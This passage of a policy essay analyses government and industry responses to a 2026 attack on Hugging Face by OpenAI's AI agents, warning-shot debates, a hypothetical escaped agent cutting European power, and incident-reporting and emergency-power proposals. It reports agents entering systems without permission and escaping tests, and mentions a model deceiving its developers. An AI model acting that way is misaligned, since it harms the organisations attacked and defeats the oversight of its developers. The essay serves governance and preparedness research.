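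Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing warned against falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory standards. But elsewhere in Congress, a Democrat and a Republican jointly proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act on 21 September, which would have a federal agency write standards for finding and controlling AI agents on an organisation's network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Mike Lawler, argues that a pause would not identify the agents already on a hospital's computers. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, proposed a far stricter bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secure systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents had already shown.

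The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, who promised to have internal teams and outside auditors check the safety of their models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on the issue (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

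The accord became more specific on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January date. They agreed to announce a process to prevent models from entering other systems unexpectedly. The accord therefore addresses the kind of failure that occurred in July, which the kill switch bill does not.

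Voluntary programmes have worked before, but under different conditions. INPO was backed by a federal regulator, and its members shared an interest in preventing accidents. AI companies share some of that interest, since another attack could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and a company that stops to fix a problem may lose them. Without published audits or a penalty for failing one, the accord could be as ineffective as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have been.

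In late September, the United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, it requires little of either country. It could keep either country from mistaking a rogue agent's attack for a deliberate one, but it would not make such an attack less likely.

### What voters wanted in November

In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained six governorships. Many of their candidates, including the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, had campaigned against data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

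More than half of voters in an NBC News exit poll said the issue they were asked about was a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but accounts differ on what that issue was. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the question as covering AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes it as being about data centres. In either case, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about rogue agents could have given the same answer, so the result is not clear evidence of support for AI safety.

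Voters' other answers suggest household costs mattered more. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked above data centres. They quote Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, describing data centres as a symbol of people's fears about losing their jobs and paying more for energy. Voters can also call something a major factor without saying what they would give up for it, which may be why the figure is so much higher than the share who named AI as a priority in polls before the election.

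Opposition to data centres did not always change votes. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed having one in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, stopped new permits for data centres before the election but lost. His opponent argued that the pause was not real. Abbott might also have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, since Republicans were losing across the country that year.

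In the election, voters directly approved more than forty local and state measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. No bill on frontier safety had advanced as far. The winning candidates had promised cheaper electricity more clearly than audits of AI models, so one would expect them to work on electricity first.

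### Which responses did the attack cause?

The attack on Hugging Face can't have caused any of the binding rules in the table, because they all came first. Illinois had already signed its law requiring audits, and New York and California had adopted theirs in 2025. California enacted more AI laws in September 2026, but its legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so the attack probably didn't prompt those bills. It may have helped them pass or changed their wording.

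On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, an EU law took effect that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so it was not a response to the attack. The law left the duties for general-purpose models in place, but in August 2026, as Americans were learning how 700 agents had attacked a company, Europe had fewer binding AI rules than it had planned.

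The evidence that the attack mattered is strongest for OpenAI's new safeguards and for the kill switch bill, whose sponsors cited the attack by name. The attack probably explains why Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in July, and perhaps why it had a Republican sponsor, but the idea behind it had already appeared in Wiener's vetoed bill of 2024.

The White House accord is harder to explain. It followed the attack by eleven weeks, during which more incidents occurred and several AI executives publicly called for slower development. An election was also five weeks away. Any of these could have persuaded Trump to be seen acting on AI. The administration had been interested in reviewing models before release since May, which shows that some officials were already worried before the attack.

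By late November a different shock was driving part of the debate. News reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive to a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November, eighteen days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress also considered adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The government could act quickly because it already had the legal power to control exports and both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The Commerce Department's rule should not be counted as a response to the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

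### Is the response building?

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal law should replace state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

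There are still good reasons to think the response is building. In December 2025 the administration was trying to remove state AI rules, and ten months later it was asking companies to hire safety auditors. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, and Wiener, who wrote California's law, has won a seat in Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group that plans to write AI bills and advise Congress after incidents. Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

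By 4 December, it was also too early to conclude much from the lack of a federal law. Only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and even the undemanding treaties that followed Chernobyl took five months.

Time alone will not remove the obstacles. The kill switch bill had not left its committee, and the FRONTIER Act was in danger of losing its Republican sponsor. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Trump had encouraged companies to police themselves and objected to anything that might slow the industry. Binding American rules on frontier safety would probably be much the same if the attack had never happened.

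The new majorities are also too small to override his veto. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every Democrat supported an AI bill and every member voted, they would need 4 Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Hawley and a few others might join them, but most of the Republicans at his hearing did not sound ready to.

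So far, the response to the attack has been fast but mostly voluntary, and the claim that it is gaining strength depends on what Congress does in 2027. Part of that claim can be checked by the end of January, when the companies should have hired their auditors and adopted their minimum standards, and New York's law should be in force. If the auditors publish their findings, outsiders will at least be able to see whether the accord has changed anything. If they report only to the companies that hired them, a team could again discover something like the message board without outsiders learning of it for about two months.

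## What the evidence implies for an AI catastrophe

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it was what AI researchers call a warning shot, an event that falls short of the worst outcome and makes a future danger credible to people who could act on it. Researchers had argued for years about whether one would come and whether governments would act in response. Many of them worry most that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could escape control and kill everyone. No society has faced anything like that, so drug disasters and reactor accidents are only a rough guide.

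### Whether rules should wait for clearer evidence

Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported laws that made AI companies disclose more about their models, but argued that much stronger action should depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Governments would also need to know enough about the danger to write rules that addressed it.

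The record partly supports Amodei. The kill switch bill appeared two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, but it did not cover the attack. A rule written before anyone has seen how AI systems fail could fit the actual failures even less well. But Amodei did not specify how much evidence would be enough, or what kind, and a company that profits from developing AI has a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

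By September he was calling for the whole industry to control its pace. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. He reached this view without a catastrophe, so evidence can persuade at least some people before one happens. But his view shifted in less than a year, and many of the rules that followed past shocks took longer than that to adopt. A government that waits for such evidence before it starts drafting rules may therefore finish too late.

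A government can instead decide in advance what evidence would trigger which rule. AI companies have voluntarily made similar "if-then commitments" to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

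### Smoke without a fire alarm

Agreeing on the evidence may be difficult. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign of approaching danger would be clear enough to make everyone act. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match humans across most intellectual work.

The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

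Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs, and expected experts to explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people concluded partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts can also be wrong about how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes his warning that people who wait will act, at best, when it is "too late to help much".

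Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that fire alarms were the wrong way to think about the problem. She argued that people respond to many dangers without an alarm, because evidence accumulates and they become less afraid of looking foolish as more people speak up. On this view, a survey or a public statement by respected researchers can partly serve as an alarm.

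Events since then support parts of both arguments. OpenAI and Adam Thierer agreed on the basic facts of the attack on Hugging Face and still disagreed about what it revealed, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the 2023 statement on extinction, signed by the heads of three leading laboratories, helped make fear of extinction respectable without any alarm. By late 2026 members of Congress were arguing openly about rogue agents, so embarrassment was no longer the main obstacle there.

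### Whether a superintelligence would give warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence would not act so clumsily that people could stop it, so any AI disaster people survive will come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the danger came from bad people and ask for permission to build a better defence against pandemics.

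They also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, because they understood every part of it. AI developers train their models rather than designing each part, so they often respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model without knowing exactly what went wrong. Each new incident may also seem less remarkable because people remember the last one.

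Some researchers now think warnings are more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Companies replace their models often, so a system with aims of its own might act too early because it expects to be retrained. Its abilities may also be uneven, so an agent that is excellent at breaking into computers could still misjudge how quickly people would notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had the skill to get in but carelessly left a detailed record.

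That attack doesn't refute the argument about superintelligence, because the agents were nowhere near that level. The response to it does count against the claim on the book's website that people had barely reacted to earlier signs. OpenAI paused some of its training, and members of both parties introduced bills.

Even a long warning may not help much. People who expect AI to advance gradually often assume that society will learn from small failures, notice warning signs and agree on the problem in time. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the response to COVID-19 to question this assumption. She pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had taught some Asian countries to respond quickly, while Western governments had mostly failed to learn from them. In early 2020 many governments also lost weeks after the warning signs were visible, partly because experts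 disagreed about how serious the signs were.

South Korea's experience with MERS supports her. That smaller disaster helped South Korea, while Britain gained much less from rehearsing its response to the same disease. If that pattern holds for AI, an accident may improve safety at the company or in the country responsible but leave others exposed. The similar break-ins that Anthropic disclosed show that other companies may share much of the danger.

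### Whether people must understand the danger first

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she argues that a disaster will not help unless people already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure, another a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has lost interest.

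She argues that an effective warning shot confirms something people had already decided would be alarming, takes a form they quickly recognise, and points to an action. She thinks experts failed to prepare even themselves. Many had said that a model deceiving its developers would be a reason to stop, but when Anthropic observed this in an experiment, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. A reader of her essay quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who calls for stricter rules "after a warning shot" may be saying only that they will support the rules once something persuades them.

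The near-miss experiments support Elmore, since the same lucky escape made people more or less careful depending on how researchers described it. The history of legislation supports her less. The thalidomide story revived a failing drug bill in 1962, although American newspapers had given the drug little prominence until that July. Public anger was enough because senators already had a bill. Having a proposal ready may therefore matter more for passing a law than preparing the public beforehand, although the public's understanding can affect whether the law addresses the right problem.

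Other people who fear an AI catastrophe think lesser events and persuasion can be enough. They note that concern about AI grew quickly in 2026, and they expect job losses to increase demand for limits. They also argue that AI differs from the usual historical examples because politicians could wait for an oil spill without personal danger, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

Personal danger did not produce an agreement in 1946, when American and Soviet leaders had good reason to fear atomic war. Persuasion before a disaster has worked, as Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias would suggest. But the clearest examples, the American ban on CFC spray cans and the biologists' moratorium of 1974, required little sacrifice. A long pause in AI development would require far more from companies and governments, so persuasion seems more likely to bring about audits or incident reports than a halt.

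### A week-long power failure

Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to an effective response. People who hope for a useful warning shot can test the idea by applying these criteria to a particular event. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and, while looking for more computing power, disables the control systems of electricity networks in five European countries. The power stays off for a week and several hundred people die.

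| Criterion | What it requires | How the power failure does |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Uncertain. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Unknown |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience a single moment of shock | Yes, unless smaller failures have made it seem normal |
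| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Partly. People expect cyberattacks, but fewer expect one that nobody ordered |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Uncertain |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | A suitable proposal and its advocates are ready | Partly. National bills exist, but no treaty |

A separate comparison of nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that a shock leads to an international agreement under five conditions: institutions with technical knowledge and the standing to bring governments together already exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is available. The power failure clearly meets only the condition that the harm crosses borders. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff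 and experience in drafting treaties, and the United States and China would each worry about giving the other an advantage.

Governments could misidentify the cause in the first few days. Engineers would find stolen passwords and damaged software, which look much the same whether a person or an agent was responsible. Some governments would suspect Russia, and others might blame old equipment. The best evidence would be in the records of an American company, which might not yet know that its agent had escaped. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If European governments accused another country before the company discovered the escape, some people would keep believing the accusation.

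People could also agree that AI was responsible and respond by using more of it. In 2025, Anthropic found that attackers had used its model for hacking, and argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. An electricity company could reasonably reach the same conclusion and buy AI systems to watch its networks. This might prevent the next power failure, but it wouldn't make AI companies test their agents more carefully, and it could give those companies more money to develop the next model.

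This response is a failure under the eight criteria because they are based on the view that only restraint can prevent extinction. Someone who considers extinction unlikely could count better defences as a success. The criteria therefore predict whether an event will lead to restraint, which is a separate question from whether restraint is the right policy.

Analysts can also easily find some unmet condition after a response has failed. The Montreal Protocol is a useful check because governments agreed on it even though the ozone layer had deteriorated over decades and the hole had not visibly killed anyone. Apparently, a shock need not be sudden or visibly harmful to lead to an agreement if a treaty is already under negotiation. Because the five conditions are drawn from a few famous cases, we can't tell which matter most, but officials can use them to see what is missing before a crisis.

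The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is probably the closest real precedent for the power failure. The malware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Chatham House reports that Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but that little international governance followed because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. Investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea, but clear attribution alone did not produce a treaty.

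According to the paper, the best results are likely to come from economic or infrastructure crises that hurt all the major powers equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. A power failure confined to Europe would not qualify, because people in the United States and China would see it in the news but not lose power themselves.

### How far AI could advance before a rule arrives

Any response would also have to keep up with the technology. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Several estimates in 2026 put the doubling time of this length at about four months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/4) over a lag of *L* months. The table also shows the growth if doubling takes seven months.

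| Lag from shock to adoption | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Chernobyl conventions) | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 14 months (Homeland Security Act) | 11 times | 4 times |
| 28 months (Montreal Protocol) | 128 times | 16 times |

If AI systems could complete eight-hour tasks when the power failed, they would be able to complete tasks of about nineteen hours by the time officials agreed a treaty, assuming it took as long as the one after Chernobyl. If it took as long as the Montreal Protocol, they would be able to complete tasks of 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Officials would be applying rules first drafted for something like an assistant to something more like a team of employees.

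Nobody knows whether the trend will last another 28 months. Small errors in the doubling time also produce large errors over long periods, as the last row of the table shows. Extrapolating to the Protocol's entry into force, at 43 months, would give growth of about 1,700 times, which is too speculative to plan around.

Task length does not measure danger either, so a 128-fold increase in task length does not mean a 128-fold increase in risk. A system that can work on a tax return for a month may be harmless, while a short task could be disastrous if it gives someone the missing step in making a weapon. Danger also depends on what the system can access, how well people supervise it and whether defenders have improved too.

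Even so, the calculation helps explain why AI rules need a way to change. In two years, a model too cheap to meet the kill switch bill's cost threshold might be as capable as the models the bill was written for. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol at reviews every few years, which was often enough because the ozone layer changed slowly. An AI regulator might have to revise technical thresholds several times a year, which would require legislators to delegate more power than they usually like to.

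Preparation could also shorten the lag before governments act. If a finished draft cut it from 28 months to five, the same trend of doubling every four months would produce 2.4-fold growth in that time rather than 128-fold. But companies can act faster than any legislature, as OpenAI did when it isolated the model responsible for most of the July attack, so a government may need their help in the first days of a crisis even if it doesn't trust them.

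### What AI crisis simulations have found

Officials can practise for an AI crisis. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have drilled since childhood. Simulations could train officials to respond to an AI crisis in the same way, and they sometimes reveal problems that nobody had identified.

In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing advanced AI. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described patterns from 43 games. Races between players were destabilising, and cooperation between countries was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game, which fits the idea that a shock opens a policy window.

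RAND, an American research organisation, ran a more specific exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks of unclear origin. Their response depended on whether they blamed a foreign government, terrorists or AI systems outside anyone's control. Officials in the power failure might also have to choose between threatening another country and asking for its help before they knew which was appropriate.

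These games are useful for finding gaps, such as a minister not knowing whom to call at an AI company. They can't show how likely any outcome is, because the designers choose the scenario and the rules, and players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Chatham House also recommends exercises in which officials practise explaining a crisis to the public, because people will hear competing accounts within hours.

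A rehearsal helps only if somebody acts on its findings. Britain rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016 but still prepared mainly for influenza. An AI exercise should therefore end with named people responsible for fixing each problem, and a later exercise should check whether the problems were fixed.

### Drafting laws and treaties in advance

A simulation may show that officials need a law they don't have. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the full version of the Chatham House paper, that a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. They want governments to draft agreements now and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until there is enough political support.

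A draft led by the United States had existed for years before governments agreed in 2016 to add powerful greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the Chernobyl conventions are an even better example of building on earlier work, since experts based them on existing guidelines. In both cases, though, governments also had a working institution to negotiate in. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, notes that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents.

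*The essential convergence* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the July launch of a report proposing a global compact on extreme AI risks. The compact's supporters want governments to cooperate before a major crisis forces them to. But a compact that requires restraint from the United States and China would face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because each would have to trust the other not to cheat. An agreement to report escaped AI agents would require much less of governments and might be ready sooner.

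Having a draft ready is also risky, because officials can use it to respond to the wrong shock, as they did when they invaded Iraq after September 11. Yudkowsky and Soares see Iraq as a precedent for using a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The precedent should also worry them, because somebody with a worse proposal could use the disaster first. Publishing drafts early would let critics find faults in them before frightened legislators have to vote.

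### Incident reports and escalation thresholds

A prepared law is of little use if officials learn about the danger too late. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a company write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not create an unacceptable danger such as a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then help contain the problem, investigate its cause and require other companies to make the same repairs.

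As written, the proposal covers only models that companies have released, so it would have missed the July attack. Ortega notes that it could extend to internal use. OpenAI might then have had to claim that agents in its tests could not reach the internet. In late May one of its teams saw agents reach it, so about six weeks before the attack the company would have had to report that the claim had weakened. The report would have depended on that team recognising what it had seen, but a legal duty would have given the team a reason to tell someone outside the company.

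Existing laws often require an AI incident to cause harm before it must be reported. Gomez, Harré and colleagues found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that under California's frontier AI law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. Most of the triggers in the EU's AI Act also depend on harm. By contrast, international health rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox, because reporting is meant to help prevent an epidemic.

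Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding which incidents need an international response. Some events, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, trigger escalation before any harm is confirmed. The test also groups small incidents that share a cause, as European financial rules already do. When they applied it to ten incidents, five warranted an international response, two a lesser alert and three neither.

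The researchers discarded three incidents, including an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison. Even thresholds designed to catch near misses can therefore exclude cases that look serious. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the test would fail, and the researchers who designed it also judged the results. In a stronger trial, officials who had not designed the test would classify incidents using only what companies knew at the time.

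Lower thresholds would catch more dangers but also cause more false alarms. Suppose AI companies record 10,000 harmless incidents and two dangerous ones in a year. If a warning system catches both dangerous incidents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, officials receive about 100 false alarms and two real ones. An automatic shutdown after every alarm would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. A first alarm should therefore lead to a limited, reversible response, such as saving the records and isolating one system while an investigator examines it.

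### Emergency powers and the risk of overreaction

Stronger evidence could justify stronger measures. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance. These powers would let officials demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Defining the conditions in advance makes it harder for a government to use any frightening event as an excuse to invoke the powers, though someone still has to decide whether the conditions have been met.

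Governments also need people who can use their legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues piloted a method for identifying the abilities governments would need in many AI crises. In the pilot, existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks than for loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios depended on up to 12 of the 13 abilities they rated, and nothing could replace a missing one. They call the results preliminary because they rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two people rating each.

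Electricity companies and cyber agencies know how to restore a power network after an attack, but few officials have practised finding copies of an escaped AI agent or ordering several cloud companies to stop them. A government could mistake its competence at restoring power for readiness to stop the agent.

Germany's reactor closures and the American reorganisation after September 11 are good reasons to fear an excessive response. In the power failure, an order to shut down every advanced AI system could disable programs engineers were using to restore electricity or hospitals were using to care for patients. Officials should know which services depend on a system before they gain the power to switch it off.

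Expiry dates can limit emergency powers, but legislators can extend the powers, as Congress did with parts of the Patriot Act. A stronger limit would make the powers lapse unless independent investigators found that they had reduced the danger. However, the investigators might miss a real benefit, and useful powers would then lapse. For a danger that could kill everyone, a government might reasonably accept more unnecessary shutdowns than it would after an ordinary industrial accident, provided it can reverse each one.
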